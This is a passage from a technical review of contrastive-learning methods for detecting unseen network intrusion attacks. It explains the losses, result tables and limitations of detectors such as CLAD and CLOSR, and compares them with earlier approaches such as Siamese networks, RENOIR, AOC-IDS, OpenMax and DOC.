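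The missing class must also play no part in tuning the detector or deciding when to stop training. Hossain, Fuad and colleagues (2026), in *The Selection Rule Decides the Winner*, measured how much this matters for a detector that looks for unusual nodes in a graph and was trained on 50 anomalies from one class. Using the test score to decide when to stop, instead of a validation set from the same class, raised the AUROC by 0.045 to 0.080 on three graphs whose "anomalies" were the smallest classes. On one of these graphs, the gain was 0.178 when they scored only unseen classes. The gain was at most 0.014 on three graphs with real fraud, but those graphs have a single anomaly class, so they can't test detection of unseen classes.

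If the labels do make some classes harder to detect, a more varied set of anomalies may help, as it did for boots. Random points are the easiest way to add variety, and they improved Lau and colleagues' ordinary classifier on 19 of 24 unseen categories across five datasets.

A team could also keep the benign-only detector and raise an alarm when either detector flags an input. In the spectrum data, combining Deep SVDD with the Deep SAD model trained on narrowband labels would give a recall of at least 93% on all four classes. The false positive rate would be between 5% and 10%, depending on how often the two flag the same normal inputs. Bringing it back to 5% would require stricter thresholds, and the team would have to measure how much that lowers recall.

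## CLAD: learning the benign distribution with known attacks as contrast

A team with labels for many kinds of attack can use them all as training anomalies. Contrastive Learning for Anomaly Detection (CLAD), which Wilkie and colleagues published in January 2026, does this. Like CLAN, which came from the same research group, it pulls benign flows together, but it pushes them away from recorded attacks instead of randomly altered flows. In its main test, CLAD trained on 11 classes of attack and detected two others with far fewer false alarms, on average, than ten competing detectors.

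### What two standard losses assume about unseen attacks

Ordinary classifiers usually train on binary cross-entropy, from which the hypersphere classifier's loss is also derived. A known attack adds 0.11 to the loss if the classifier gives it a 0.9 probability of being an attack, and 2.30 if that probability is 0.1. Attacks absent from the training data add nothing to the loss, so their probabilities depend on how the network extrapolates. Trusting those probabilities means accepting the closed-world assumption that the training data covers every kind of attack. The classifier also learns the class proportions of its training data, so one trained mostly on benign traffic tends to label too much traffic as benign.

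Supervised contrastive loss reduces this bias by comparing flows with each other. Khosla and colleagues introduced it in *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020), and *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (2025) describes it as an extension of InfoNCE to labelled data. Every flow in the batch takes a turn as the anchor, the reference point for the comparisons. If $P(i)$ is the set of other flows in the anchor's class, the loss for anchor $i$ is

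$$L_i=-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\ln\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a\neq i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_a/\tau)}.$$

This loss treats all classes alike. Benign flows form one cluster, and each known type of attack forms its own. An unseen attack has no cluster, and the loss does nothing to keep it out of the benign cluster.

Wilkie and colleagues also object to labelling each kind of attack separately, because the classes then have to divide the sphere between them. With $N_c$ kinds of attack plus benign traffic, the most even arrangement gives every pair of cluster centres a cosine of $-1/N_c$. (They write $1/(N_c+1)$, which can't be right, because with one kind of attack the two centres should be opposite each other, with a cosine of −1.) With 11 kinds of attack, the cosine is −0.09, so every attack cluster is only slightly more than a right angle from the benign one. If all attacks share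 a single label, their cluster can lie directly opposite the benign one.

### Earlier contrastive detectors that used attacks

Siamese networks are the simplest contrastive detectors. Two copies of one encoder, with the same weights, process a pair of flows and measure the distance $d$ between the embeddings. The loss for the pair is

$$d^2 \;\text{ for the same class},\qquad \max(0,\,m-d)^2\;\text{ for different classes},$$

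so training pulls flows of the same class together and pushes other pairs at least a margin $m$ apart.

Hindy, Tachtatzis and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Siamese Networks for One-Shot Intrusion Detection Model*, used a Siamese network to recognise a new kind of attack without retraining. They left one attack class out of the training data, then compared each test flow with a random example of every class, including the new one. In each round, the class of the closest example received a vote, and they assigned the flow to the class with the most votes.

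With five votes per flow, the network correctly classified 67% to 95% of attacks from the missing class, depending on which of four CIC-IDS2017 classes was missing. It classified 1% to 15% of them as benign, but flagged 12% to 28% of benign flows as attacks. When the missing class was password guessing over SSH, four fifths of the false alarms were matches to that class. The encoder had evidently placed this attack close to benign traffic.

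The method also needs labelled examples of the new attack, so it can't detect one that nobody has recorded. The test had a generous supply of examples, with fresh ones drawn from half of the new class for every flow. An analyst with only five examples would have to reuse them.

RENOIR, which Andresini, Appice and Malerba presented in *Autoencoder-based Deep Metric Learning for Network Intrusion Detection*, replaces random examples with reconstructions. One autoencoder trains on benign flows and another on attacks, and each then reconstructs every flow. Let $d_+$ be the distance, in a learned embedding, between a flow and its reconstruction by the autoencoder for its own class, and let $d_-$ be the distance to the other reconstruction. The loss is

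$$\ln\big(1+e^{\,d_+-d_-}\big).$$

RENOIR assigns a new flow to the class whose autoencoder reconstructs it more closely. On CIC-IDS2017, it caught 97.3% of attacks and flagged 1.5% of benign flows, after training on a random sample of the same five days of traffic. RENOIR has to choose one of the two classes even when both autoencoders reconstruct a flow badly, so it may accept an unseen attack because the benign reconstruction is slightly closer.

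Neither detector works well with few attack examples. In *Few-Shot Network Intrusion Detection Using Online Triplet Mining*, Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues (2026) trained RENOIR on 10 to 160 flows of each known attack. Its false positive rate was 0.7% to 0.9% on Lycos2017 and 2.6% to 11.9% on CIC-IDS2017. In a related test that also required naming the attack, a Siamese network flagged 7% to 16% of benign flows on Lycos2017.

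AOC-IDS had already dropped the equal treatment of benign traffic and attacks. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *AOC-IDS*, reasoned that normal behaviour is fairly consistent, while attacks differ from one another. They therefore used only normal flows as anchors and all attacks as negatives. For normal flows $i$ and $j$, the loss is

$$L_{ij}=-\ln\frac{\exp(h_{ij}/\tau)}{\exp(h_{ij}/\tau)+\sum_{i'}\sum_k\exp(h_{i'k}/\tau)},$$

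where $h$ is the cosine similarity and the double sum covers every pair of a normal flow $i'$ and an attack $k$. No term pulls attacks together. To classify a flow, AOC-IDS measures its similarity to the average normal embedding and decides which of two fitted Gaussians, one for normal flows and one for attacks, makes that similarity more likely.

On NSL-KDD, whose test data include types of attack absent from the training data, AOC-IDS caught over 91% of unseen attacks in each of four categories. Its overall recall was 96.2% and its precision 86.0%, which implies a false positive rate of about 21%, given the test set's 12,833 attacks and 9,711 normal connections. A version trained with cross-entropy had a recall of only 61.0%, but its false positive rate was also lower, at about 7%, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the loss from that of the threshold.

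### The von Mises–Fisher distribution

CLAD starts from a probability distribution for the benign cluster. An ordinary Gaussian doesn't suit embeddings of length 1, because it spreads through the whole space while the embeddings lie on a sphere. The von Mises–Fisher distribution is a bell-shaped density on the sphere itself. It peaks in one direction, $\mu$, and falls off equally on all sides:

$$f(z)=C(\kappa)\,e^{\kappa\,\mu\cdot z}.$$

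The concentration $\kappa$ sets how narrow the bell is, and $C(\kappa)$ makes the total probability equal 1. With $\kappa=0$, the density is the same everywhere. With $\kappa=10$, it drops to 26% of its peak value at an angle of 30 degrees and to about 0.005% at a right angle.

Since $\mu\cdot z=1-2d(z,\mu)$, where $d$ is the cosine distance scaled to run from 0 to 1, the density depends only on the distance from the benign centroid $\mu$. Ranking flows by this distance is therefore the same as ranking them by how unlikely they are under this distribution.

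### Deriving the loss

Wilkie and colleagues derive the CLAD loss in four steps:

1. Assume that benign embeddings follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution with centre $\mu_0$, and that known attacks, all taken together, follow another with centre $\mu_1$. Apart from a constant factor, the ratio of the benign density to the attack density is

$$\frac{\exp(-\kappa_0\,d(z,\mu_0))}{\exp(-\kappa_1\,d(z,\mu_1))}.$$

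2. Make this ratio as large as possible for benign flows. This means minimising the average of $\kappa_0\,d(z_i,\mu_0)-\kappa_1\,d(z_i,\mu_1)$ over the benign flows in the batch. Attacks are never anchors.

3. As in CLAN's derivation, replace the distance to each centre with the average distance to the batch's flows from that group. If $z'$ is a random embedding from a von Mises–Fisher distribution with centre $\mu$, its mean is $A\mu$ for some $A$ between 0 and 1. Therefore

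$$\mathbb{E}[d(z,z')]=\frac{1-A}{2}+A\,d(z,\mu),$$

   which rises in a straight line with the distance to the centre.

4. Give both groups the same concentration, replace minus the distance to attacks with one minus that distance, and square the distance terms.

With $B_0$ for the benign flows in the batch, $P(i)$ for the benign flows other than $i$, and $N(i)$ for the attacks, the result is

$$L_{\text{CLAD}}=\frac{1}{|B_0|}\sum_{i\in B_0}\left[\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}d(z_i,z_p)^2+\frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{n\in N(i)}\big(1-d(z_i,z_n)\big)^2\right].$$

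The squares do not follow from the density ratio. Wilkie and colleagues added them so that badly placed pairs have more influence on training.

After training, CLAD computes the benign centroid $\mu_0$ from the training data and scores a new flow by

$$s(x)=-\,\phi(x)\cdot\mu_0.$$

The score runs from −1 at the centroid to 1 on the opposite side of the sphere. As with CLAN, each flow takes one pass through the encoder and one comparison. CLAD processed 2.31 million flows a second on a single graphics card, which is more than a network with a million flows a day carries in two days.

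### Three points on a circle

This example adds a known attack at $(-0.6,0.8)$ to the benign flows at $(1,0)$ and $(0.96,0.28)$ from the CLAN example. The table gives the terms of the CLAD loss.

| Anchor | Distance to other benign flow | Squared | Distance to attack | (1 − distance) squared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.80 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| $(0.96,0.28)$ | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.676 | 0.105 | 0.105 |

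The loss is the mean of the two totals, 0.073. Nearly all of it comes from the attack, although the attack is already more than a right angle away from both benign flows. Moving the attack to $(-1,0)$, directly opposite the first benign flow, lowers the loss to 0.0006. Moving it to $(0,1)$ raises the loss to 0.33.

Squaring the terms makes the pair farthest from its target move most. A squared term changes at a rate of twice its distance from the target, so the pull between the benign flows has a strength of 0.04 and the push between the attack and the second benign flow has a strength of 0.65. Without squares, both strengths would be 1, and training would keep pulling on benign flows that are already close together.

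If a second attack lies at $(-0.6,-0.8)$, it is 0.64 from the first. A Siamese network that treats both attacks as one class would add $0.64^2=0.41$ to the loss for this pair. CLAD adds nothing for the pair because neither attack is an anchor.

### How CLAD differs from a classifier

Wilkie and colleagues argue that CLAD models only benign traffic and uses attacks merely to normalise that model, so it avoids the closed-world assumption about attacks. The mathematics supports this claim less than they suggest.

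CLAD starts from the ratio of benign density to attack density. An ideal classifier also judges flows by this ratio, as explained in the discussion of Deep SAD. In both cases, the training data provide only known attacks for estimating the attack density.

Attacks can still form a cluster when they aren't used as anchors. Each point on a sphere has only one opposite point, so the loss reaches zero only if the encoder puts all benign flows at one point and all known attacks at the opposite point. The distance to one centre then determines the distance to the other, so ignoring the attack centre when scoring doesn't change the ranking.

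Unlike an ordinary classifier's score, CLAD's score has a limit at the benign end, as the hypersphere classifier's does. No flow can score as more benign than the centroid, and the detector can be set to accept only flows within a small cap around it. Whether unseen attacks land outside the cap depends on the encoder, so the evidence for CLAD is experimental.

### Results on known and unseen attacks

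In the main experiment, Wilkie and colleagues split each Lycos2017 class evenly between training and testing, except for Heartbleed and SQL injection, which they used only for testing, as in the CLAN study. They trained each detector 20 times and averaged the results. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is an ordinary neural-network classifier trained with cross-entropy. DAE-LR is an autoencoder with an extra penalty that keeps benign embeddings compact.

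| Detector | Trained on attacks | AUROC, known | FPR@95, known | AUROC, unseen | FPR@95, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAD | yes | 0.9999 | 0.025% | 0.997 | 0.53% |
| RENOIR | yes | 0.9998 | 0.030% | 0.886 | 18.3% |
| MLP | yes | 0.9996 | 0.10% | 0.534 | 50.0% |
| Siamese network | yes | 0.9991 | 0.13% | 0.845 | 16.6% |
| DUAD | no | 0.935 | 25.3% | 0.936 | 11.9% |
| DAE-LR | no | 0.911 | 21.4% | 0.889 | 17.2% |
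| Autoencoder | no | 0.857 | 20.5% | 0.841 | 18.5% |
| One-class SVM | no | 0.812 | 25.4% | 0.869 | 17.7% |
| Isolation forest | no | 0.768 | 58.6% | 0.838 | 38.4% |
| Deep SVDD | no | 0.736 | 62.1% | 0.852 | 34.8% |

On known attacks, all four detectors trained with labels were nearly perfect, and CLAD's lead in FPR@95 (the share of benign flows flagged when 95% of attacks are caught) was not statistically significant. Having labels mattered much more than the choice among these four methods. For password guessing against web pages, catching 95% of the attacks meant flagging 92% of benign flows with DUAD, 32% with the autoencoder and 0.03% with CLAD.

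CLAD's main advantage is on unseen attacks, where its mean FPR@95 was less than a twentieth of the next best method's. Class imbalance probably doesn't explain the MLP's poor average, because Wilkie and colleagues balanced the classes in the training batches.

At a false positive rate of 0.53%, the million-flow network would have about 5,300 false alarms a day. If all 100 daily attacks were of unseen kinds, there would also be 95 correct alarms, so about one alarm in 57 would be real. An autoencoder with a false positive rate of 18.5% would raise about 185,000 false alarms. At CLAD's false positive rate for known attacks, there would be about 250 false alarms, and more than a quarter of all alarms would be real.

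The mean of 0.53% also slightly understates the false positive rate in use, because FPR@95 sets a separate threshold for each class. Catching 95% of Heartbleed flows required a false positive rate of 0.73%, and catching 95% of SQL injection flows required 0.33%. A team has to choose one threshold, so catching 95% of both would require a rate of at least 0.73%, or about 7,300 false alarms a day.

The comparison leaves out the methods most similar to CLAD. It doesn't include Deep SAD or the hypersphere classifier, which also combine a benign cluster with labelled anomalies, or AOC-IDS, even though Wilkie and colleagues cite it. The results therefore can't show whether CLAD's loss is better than other ways of adding attacks to a model of benign traffic.

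### Heartbleed and SQL injection

The two unseen classes, SQL injection and Heartbleed, gave very different results. SQL injection inserts database commands into the text that a visitor sends to a website. The training data include related attacks, such as password guessing against web pages and cross-site scripting, which plants hostile code in a page. Heartbleed exploits a bug in widely used encryption software to read a server's memory, and no training class is as similar to it as those web attacks are to SQL injection.

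| Detector | Heartbleed AUROC | Heartbleed FPR@95 | SQL injection AUROC | SQL injection FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAD | 0.996 | 0.73% | 0.998 | 0.33% |
| MLP | 0.072 | 99.4% | 0.996 | 0.55% |
| Siamese network | 0.692 | 32.6% | 0.997 | 0.65% |
| RENOIR | 0.781 | 33.9% | 0.992 | 2.7% |
| DAE-LR | 0.9998 | 0.08% | 0.778 | 34.4% |
| Autoencoder | 0.995 | 2.3% | 0.686 | 34.7% |
| DUAD | 0.987 | 1.9% | 0.884 | 21.9% |

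On SQL injection, the ordinary classifier did almost as well as CLAD. It was trained without labelled examples of this attack, but the other web attacks seem to have been similar enough for it to detect SQL injection anyway. All the benign-only detectors did much worse, so SQL injection is evidently fairly hard to distinguish from normal traffic with a model trained only on benign data.

On Heartbleed, the MLP's AUROC was 0.072, much worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Reversing its scores would have given an AUROC of 0.928, so the scores did separate Heartbleed from benign traffic, but in the wrong direction. Training on other attacks had led the MLP to treat the features that distinguish Heartbleed as signs of benign traffic, which is a severe failure of the closed-world assumption about attacks.

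Heartbleed is easy to detect with benign data alone. DAE-LR, the best benign-only detector on this class, did slightly better than CLAD, with about a ninth of the false positive rate. Research on relative scoring bias suggests that training with labelled attacks, as CLAD does, can cause this kind of loss.

CLAD's strength is that it does well on both classes, but a team could get a similar result by running two of the older detectors, DAE-LR and the MLP, and raising an alarm when either flags a flow. With DAE-LR at its threshold for Heartbleed and the MLP at its threshold for SQL injection, the pair would catch at least 95% of each class. Its false positive rate would be at most about 0.64% (the sum of $0.08\%$ and $0.55\%$ before rounding), compared with at least 0.73% for CLAD. Both rates depend on thresholds that nobody could set without examples of the attacks, and knowing the results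 made the pair easier to choose. Still, on these two classes, CLAD has no clear advantage over combining a classifier with a benign-only detector.

The numbers for single classes are also fragile. In their few-shot study of the same dataset, Wilkie and colleagues excluded Heartbleed and SQL injection because these classes have too few flows to evaluate reliably.

### Do unseen attacks lie at right angles to benign traffic?

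Wilkie and colleagues state that CLAD puts benign flows close to the centroid, known attacks far away and unseen attacks at right angles to it. This is reasonable because a random direction in a space with many dimensions is usually nearly at right angles to any fixed one, and training gives an unseen attack no particular direction.

They tested this by withholding two more attack classes, which they do not name, and measuring distances from the centroid. The cosine distance runs from 0 to 2, with 1 corresponding to a right angle. The table compares CLAD with the ordinary contrastive loss used for Siamese networks.

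| Training loss | Benign flows | Known attacks | Unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAD | 0.004 | 1.92 | 0.043 |
| Ordinary contrastive loss | 0.002 | 1.16 | 0.00002 |

The measurements contradict the claim, although Wilkie and colleagues describe them as consistent with it. A distance of 0.043 corresponds to an angle of 17 degrees from the centroid, while known attacks lie at about 157 degrees. The unseen attacks' distances had a standard deviation of 0.011, so hardly any of these attacks can have been near a right angle.

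The paper also reports the normalised rank of the embeddings, which is the share of available dimensions they occupy. The rank was 0.0625 for known classes, which fits the two opposite poles, since both lie on one line. It was 0.4375 for withheld classes, which shows that unseen attacks point in more varied directions. This difference doesn't establish the claim, because rank doesn't measure distance from the centroid, and flows can spread in many directions while staying within 17 degrees of it.

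Even so, the unseen attacks are on average 11 times as far from the centroid as benign flows, which can be enough to detect them, but the choice of threshold is critical. A threshold halfway between benign traffic and known attacks, at about 0.96, would catch almost all known attacks and miss practically every unseen one. If the distances of unseen attacks follow a Gaussian, catching 95% of them requires a threshold of about 0.025, or 13 degrees.

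Wilkie and colleagues recommend deciding how many false alarms analysts can handle and setting the threshold accordingly on held-out benign flows. Recall of nearly 100% on known attacks then gives no information about whether the threshold is tight enough for new attacks.

The ordinary contrastive loss did much worse. It put unseen attacks almost exactly on the benign centroid, closer to it than the average benign flow was. It also put many known attacks close to the centroid. A limit at the benign end of the score is therefore not enough to protect a detector, because an encoder can map an unseen attack to the centroid.

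Both networks still contained the information needed to detect the attacks. Wilkie and colleagues froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its internal features, using labels for the withheld classes. The classifier could separate those classes from benign traffic. A nearest-neighbour classifier of traffic types also performed about equally well with both losses, with a mean recall of 0.888 for CLAD and 0.877 for the ordinary loss. CLAD's advantage is that it places unseen attacks where a detector can find them without having examples of them.

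This is the most direct evidence that CLAD's loss helps with unseen attacks, but it comes from two classes. The two losses also differ in more than the choice of anchors, so the experiment doesn't show whether using only benign anchors caused the improvement.

### Ablations

Other experiments changed one part of CLAD at a time. They used validation data from known classes, so they show which choices help with known attacks, but those results may not carry over to new ones.

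CLAD penalises an attack at any distance short of the opposite pole, which is equivalent to a margin of 1. Wilkie and colleagues also tried margins from 0.1 to 0.9, where an attack beyond the margin no longer affects training. The AUROC tended to rise as the margin approached 1 when distances were squared, but fluctuated when they were not. In the main experiment, the margin was left free in the search for settings, and every optimised model ended up with a margin of 1.

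Step 4 of the derivation gives both groups the same concentration, which weights the pulling and pushing terms equally. Varying the pulling term's share from 0.1 to 0.9 made little difference to AUROC, which averaged 0.9996 with a standard deviation of 0.0006.

Four reference points for scoring all gave an AUROC of 0.9996: the centroid, the median, a mean without extreme values, and the most central benign flow. Scoring by distance to the nearest neighbour, which earlier contrastive detectors relied on, gave only 0.645.

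A few stray benign flows could explain this failure. In the previous experiment, benign distances had a mean of 0.004 but a standard deviation of 0.063, which is possible only if some benign flows lie very far from the centroid, at least one of them by more than a right angle. If the training data contain similar strays near the attack pole, attacks there will be close to a benign flow and look harmless. A handful of strays among hundreds of thousands of flows hardly moves the centroid.

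The same robustness may not hold if many training labels are wrong. Wilkie and colleagues did not test CLAD with attacks hidden among the benign training flows or against an intruder who imitates benign traffic, and they leave both tests to later work.

### The remaining assumption about benign traffic

CLAD can relax the closed-world assumption about attacks, but it still relies on that assumption for benign data. Its centroid and threshold both come from recorded benign traffic, so a harmless program that maps outside the accepted cap raises an alarm.

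The earlier two-feature example shows how both kinds of error can survive. Suppose the only known attack has packets of three times the usual length. An encoder can place each flow on a circle at an angle of

$$\theta=90^\circ\times(x_1-1),$$

where $x_1$ is the relative packet length. The four benign flows, with packets of 0.9 or 1.1 times the usual length, then lie at −9 and 9 degrees and the attack at 180 degrees, which gives a CLAD loss of only 0.0004.

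The harmless video-call program, whose packets are 1.5 times the usual length, lands at 45 degrees. That is 24 times as far from the centroid as the benign training flows, so it raises a false alarm. The data theft has packets of the usual length and lands exactly on the centroid, so the detector misses it. If the training set included an attack that sends out a lot of data, the encoder would have to use the other feature. The detector could then catch the theft, but nothing in the loss would bring the video call closer to other benign traffic.

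The experiment on Lycos2017 was unlikely to reveal false alarms of this kind. The benign flows for training and testing came from the same recording, so the false positive rate of 0.53% applies to benign traffic much like the training data. Wilkie and colleagues list use on other networks as future work.

AOC-IDS retrains on its own decisions to keep up with changing traffic. In the NSL-KDD experiment, Zhang and colleagues first trained it on a labelled fifth of the training data. It then labelled new connections itself and retrained after every 2,000. The system randomly reversed 20% of these labels to avoid reinforcing its mistakes too strongly.

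Retraining raised recall from 87.1% to 96.2%, but the reported precision implies that the false positive rate also rose, from about 15% to 21%. When such a system mistakes a new benign program for an attack, it usually adds the program's flows to its training data as attacks. The next update then trains the model to separate normal traffic from those flows, so the false alarms may persist until someone corrects the labels.

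## CLOSR: naming known attacks and rejecting unknown ones

CLAD labels a flow as benign or hostile, but analysts also need to know the kind of attack, because they respond differently to password guessing and to a flood. An ordinary classifier can name known attacks but has no label for a new one. Open-set recognition assigns an input to a known class or reports that it belongs to none of them. Wilkie and colleagues extended CLAD to do this and called the result Contrastive Learning for Open-Set Recognition (CLOSR). It separated unseen attacks from known traffic much better than earlier methods, but it made slightly more errors on known traffic.

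A flow labeled "unknown" may be harmless. Benign traffic is one of the known classes, so "unknown" is also the correct label for traffic from a harmless program absent from the training data.

### OpenMax, DOC and two-stage detectors

Most classifiers compute a score $v_c$ for each class and turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, $e^{v_c}/\sum_j e^{v_j}$. If a flow scores 6 for port scan, 2 for benign and 1 for flood, softmax gives port scan a probability of 98%. The probabilities of the known classes always add up to 1, so softmax cannot assign any probability to an unknown class.

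Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, replaced softmax with OpenMax, which adds an unknown class to a trained network:

1. For each class, average the score vectors of the training examples that the network classified correctly.
2. Measure how far those examples lie from their average, and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the 20 largest distances.
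3. For a new input, use each class's Weibull distribution to estimate the probability $F_c$ that the input is an outlier for that class.
4. Transfer a share of each leading class's score to the unknown class, then apply softmax to the revised scores.

If OpenMax revises the top $\alpha$ classes, the share it takes from the class ranked $r$ is

$$w_c=\frac{\alpha-r}{\alpha}\,F_c.$$

(The formula printed in the paper has $1-F_c$ in place of $F_c$, which would reject the most typical inputs and contradicts the paper's own description.) Suppose OpenMax moves 60% of the port-scan score in the example to the unknown class and leaves the other two scores unchanged. Port scan then scores 2.4 and the unknown class 3.6, which gives the unknown class a probability of 63%.

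In a test on 80,000 images, OpenMax classified 3,450 more correctly than softmax did with the best rejection threshold. It performed poorly on unknown objects that closely resemble a known class, such as a new species of shark.

DOC, which Shu, Xu and Liu (2017), in *DOC*, designed for text, gives each class its own yes-or-no output. Each output estimates the probability $p$ that an input belongs to the class, independently of the others. On training examples of class $c$, $p$ should be close to 1, so DOC measures its typical deviation from 1, $\sigma_c$, and sets the threshold

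$$t_c=\max(0.5,\;1-3\sigma_c).$$

With $\sigma_c=0.05$, the threshold is 0.85. DOC rejects an input if every class's probability is below its threshold. On newsgroup posts with 5 of 20 topics known, DOC had a macro F1 of 0.823, against 0.357 for OpenMax. But DOC models only how confident each output usually is, not where the class lies. Each output still accepts a half-space, so an unknown input far from all training data can get a probability close to 1.

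A two-stage detector uses separate models for detection and naming. *A Novel Multi-Stage Approach for Hierarchical Intrusion Detection* (Verkerken, D'Hooge and colleagues, 2023) reported one that correctly classified 41 of 47 zero-day attacks. With so few attacks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 75% to 94%. In the version Wilkie and colleagues describe, an autoencoder models normal traffic, a random forest learns the known classes, and thresholds on both determine which flows are labelled unknown. *MI²DAS* (2026) describes a variant that first separates abnormal from normal traffic and then applies a novelty detector fitted to known attacks.

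### One sphere for each class

CLOSR combines detection and naming in one network. On a single sphere, more classes leave less room between them, so CLOSR gives each class its own:

1. A shared network turns a flow into an intermediate vector $z=\phi(x)$.
2. For each known class $c$, including benign traffic, a linear projection $h_c$ maps $z$ to a point on that class's unit sphere.
3. Training applies the CLAD loss on every sphere and adds up the results. On the port-scan sphere, for example, it pulls port scans together and pushes all other traffic, benign flows included, to the opposite side.
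4. After training, CLOSR computes a centroid $\mu_c$ for each class on its own sphere.

A new flow then has one cosine similarity per class, $a_c=h_c(z)\cdot\mu_c$. CLOSR applies softmax to these cosines to get class probabilities $p_c$, and the most probable class supplies the name. To decide whether the flow is unknown, it computes

$$s(x)=-\sum_c p_c\,a_c^2.$$

The score runs from −1 to 0, and CLOSR rejects a flow whose score is above a threshold. A score near 0 means the flow is nearly at right angles to the centroids of its likely classes. The table gives three invented flows for a detector with three classes.

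| Flow | Benign cosine | Flood cosine | Port-scan cosine | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known flood | −0.9 | 0.95 | −0.9 | −0.88 |
| Unseen attack near right angles | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| Unseen attack opposite every centroid | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.81 |

The last row shows a weakness of squaring. Every projection puts this flow on the side for traffic outside its class, which is strong evidence that the flow belongs to none of the known classes. But squaring removes the minus signs, so the flow looks almost as familiar as the known flood. Wilkie and colleagues do not report how often this happens.

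The probabilities also favour the likely classes only mildly, because cosines never exceed 1. With 12 known classes, a flow whose cosine is 1 with its own class's centroid and −1 with all the others has a probability of just 40% for its own class.

### The central limit argument

The squared cosine comes from an assumption about unseen attacks. Suppose their embeddings spread evenly over a sphere in $k$ dimensions. Each coordinate of $h_c(z)$ then has mean 0 and variance $1/k$. The cosine is a weighted sum of these coordinates,

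$$a_c=\sum_{j=1}^{k}h_c(z)_j\,\mu_{c,j},$$

and the coordinates are only weakly correlated. By the central limit theorem, such a sum approaches a Gaussian as $k$ grows. Its mean is 0 and its variance is $\sum_j\mu_{c,j}^2/k=1/k$, because the centroid has length 1. The logarithm of this Gaussian's density is $-k a_c^2/2$ plus a constant, so a higher value of $-a_c^2$ means that the cosine is more typical of an unseen attack.

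With 64 dimensions, the standard deviation of the cosine is 0.125, and 95% of unseen attacks should lie within about 14 degrees of a right angle. This follows from the premise, but training doesn't enforce the premise. Neural networks tend to map similar inputs to similar outputs, so an attack that resembles benign traffic will probably land near the benign centroid.

To support the premise, Wilkie and colleagues cite the rank measurement from the CLAD experiment, which was 0.4375 for the withheld attack classes and 0.0625 for known ones. This support is only partial, because embeddings spread evenly over the sphere would occupy all the dimensions and have a rank of 1.

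In the same series of experiments, unseen attacks lay only about 17 degrees from the benign centroid, which contradicts the premise more directly. But both measurements come from CLAD, which has one projection, so they don't show where CLOSR's separate projections put unseen attacks.

The score can work even if the premise is false, as long as unseen attacks have less extreme cosines than known traffic. On validation data, CLOSR's score had an open-set AUC of 0.994. (Open-set AUC is the probability that a random unknown input scores higher than a random known one.) A version that used only the cosine for the predicted class had an AUC of 0.952. An energy score, which is high when an input has a low cosine with every centroid, would reject the flow in the last row of the table, but its overall AUC was 0.980, slightly below CLOSR's.

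### Results on known and unseen traffic

The main test used the same Lycos2017 split as the CLAD test, with Heartbleed and SQL injection unseen. CROSR extends OpenMax by also learning to reconstruct its inputs.

| Method | Accuracy on known classes | Open-set AUC | Accuracy × AUC | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOSR | 99.53% | 0.974 | 0.969 | 0.53% |
| Two-stage detector | 99.66% | 0.801 | 0.799 | 0.19% |
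| CROSR | 99.49% | 0.748 | 0.745 | 0.57% |
| Siamese network | 99.77% | 0.721 | 0.719 | 0.07% |
| OpenMax | 99.56% | 0.720 | 0.717 | 0.47% |
| DOC | 99.55% | 0.570 | 0.568 | 0.49% |

CLOSR has a large advantage on unseen attacks, while all the methods classified known traffic almost equally well. Even small differences in accuracy matter on a busy network. If the false positive rates apply to benign flows, the million-flow network would have about 5,300 false alarms a day with CLOSR and 700 with the Siamese network. These rates only cover classification among known classes, so benign flows that CLOSR rejects as unknown would cause more false alarms.

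Wilkie and colleagues call the product of accuracy and AUC "OpenAUC", but Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *OpenAUC*, defined that measure differently. They draw one known and one unknown input at random. OpenAUC is the probability that the classifier names the known input correctly and also gives the unknown input the higher score:

$$\text{OpenAUC}=P\big(\hat y(x_k)=y_k \;\text{ and }\; s(x_u)>s(x_k)\big).$$

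They proved that the product of accuracy and AUC can stay the same while a model gets worse. Suppose a classifier names one of two known flows correctly, and an unknown flow scores higher than only one of the two. Accuracy and AUC are both 0.5, so the product is 0.25. If the unknown flow outscores the correctly named flow, OpenAUC is 0.5. If it outscores the misnamed one, OpenAUC is 0, because no pair has both a correctly named known flow and an unknown flow that outscores it.

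The difference hardly matters here, because nearly all the names are correct. The probability that both conditions hold is at most the smaller of accuracy and AUC, and at least their sum minus 1. CLOSR's true OpenAUC is therefore between 0.969 and 0.974, and the two-stage detector's is between 0.798 and 0.801.

More importantly, the results don't include a false positive rate for rejecting unknown flows. By the bound from the BETH example, an AUC of 0.974 guarantees only that catching 95% of unseen attacks would mean rejecting at most 52% of known traffic, though the true share may be far lower. CLAD needed a false positive rate of 0.53% on the same two attacks, so a team could use CLAD to raise alarms and CLOSR only to sort them.

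### Combining the models, and the cost of more classes

Wilkie and colleagues suggest combining two models, using CLOSR to reject unknown flows and the Siamese network to name the rest. This gives an accuracy of 99.77% and an open-set AUC of 0.974, the best result in each column. The product of the two rises only from 0.969 to 0.972, but the share of known flows given the wrong name falls by about half, from 0.47% to 0.23%.

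The Siamese network uses more memory than CLOSR and takes longer to process a single flow because it searches the training set for similar flows. It needs 19 milliseconds for one flow and 3.4 gigabytes of graphics memory for a batch of 1,024, while CLOSR needs 0.4 milliseconds and 33 megabytes. In large batches, their speeds are similar, at 2.3 and 2.7 million flows a second.

CLOSR grows with the number of classes, since each class needs another projection and another term in the loss. If the intermediate vector has 1,000 numbers and each sphere has 16 dimensions, every class adds 16,000 weights. The 12 known classes in this test would add 192,000 weights, a small part of a network with 3 million. A thousand classes would add 16 million, so the design suits intrusion detection better than recognising thousands of kinds of object.

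### Other open-set detectors of 2025 and 2026

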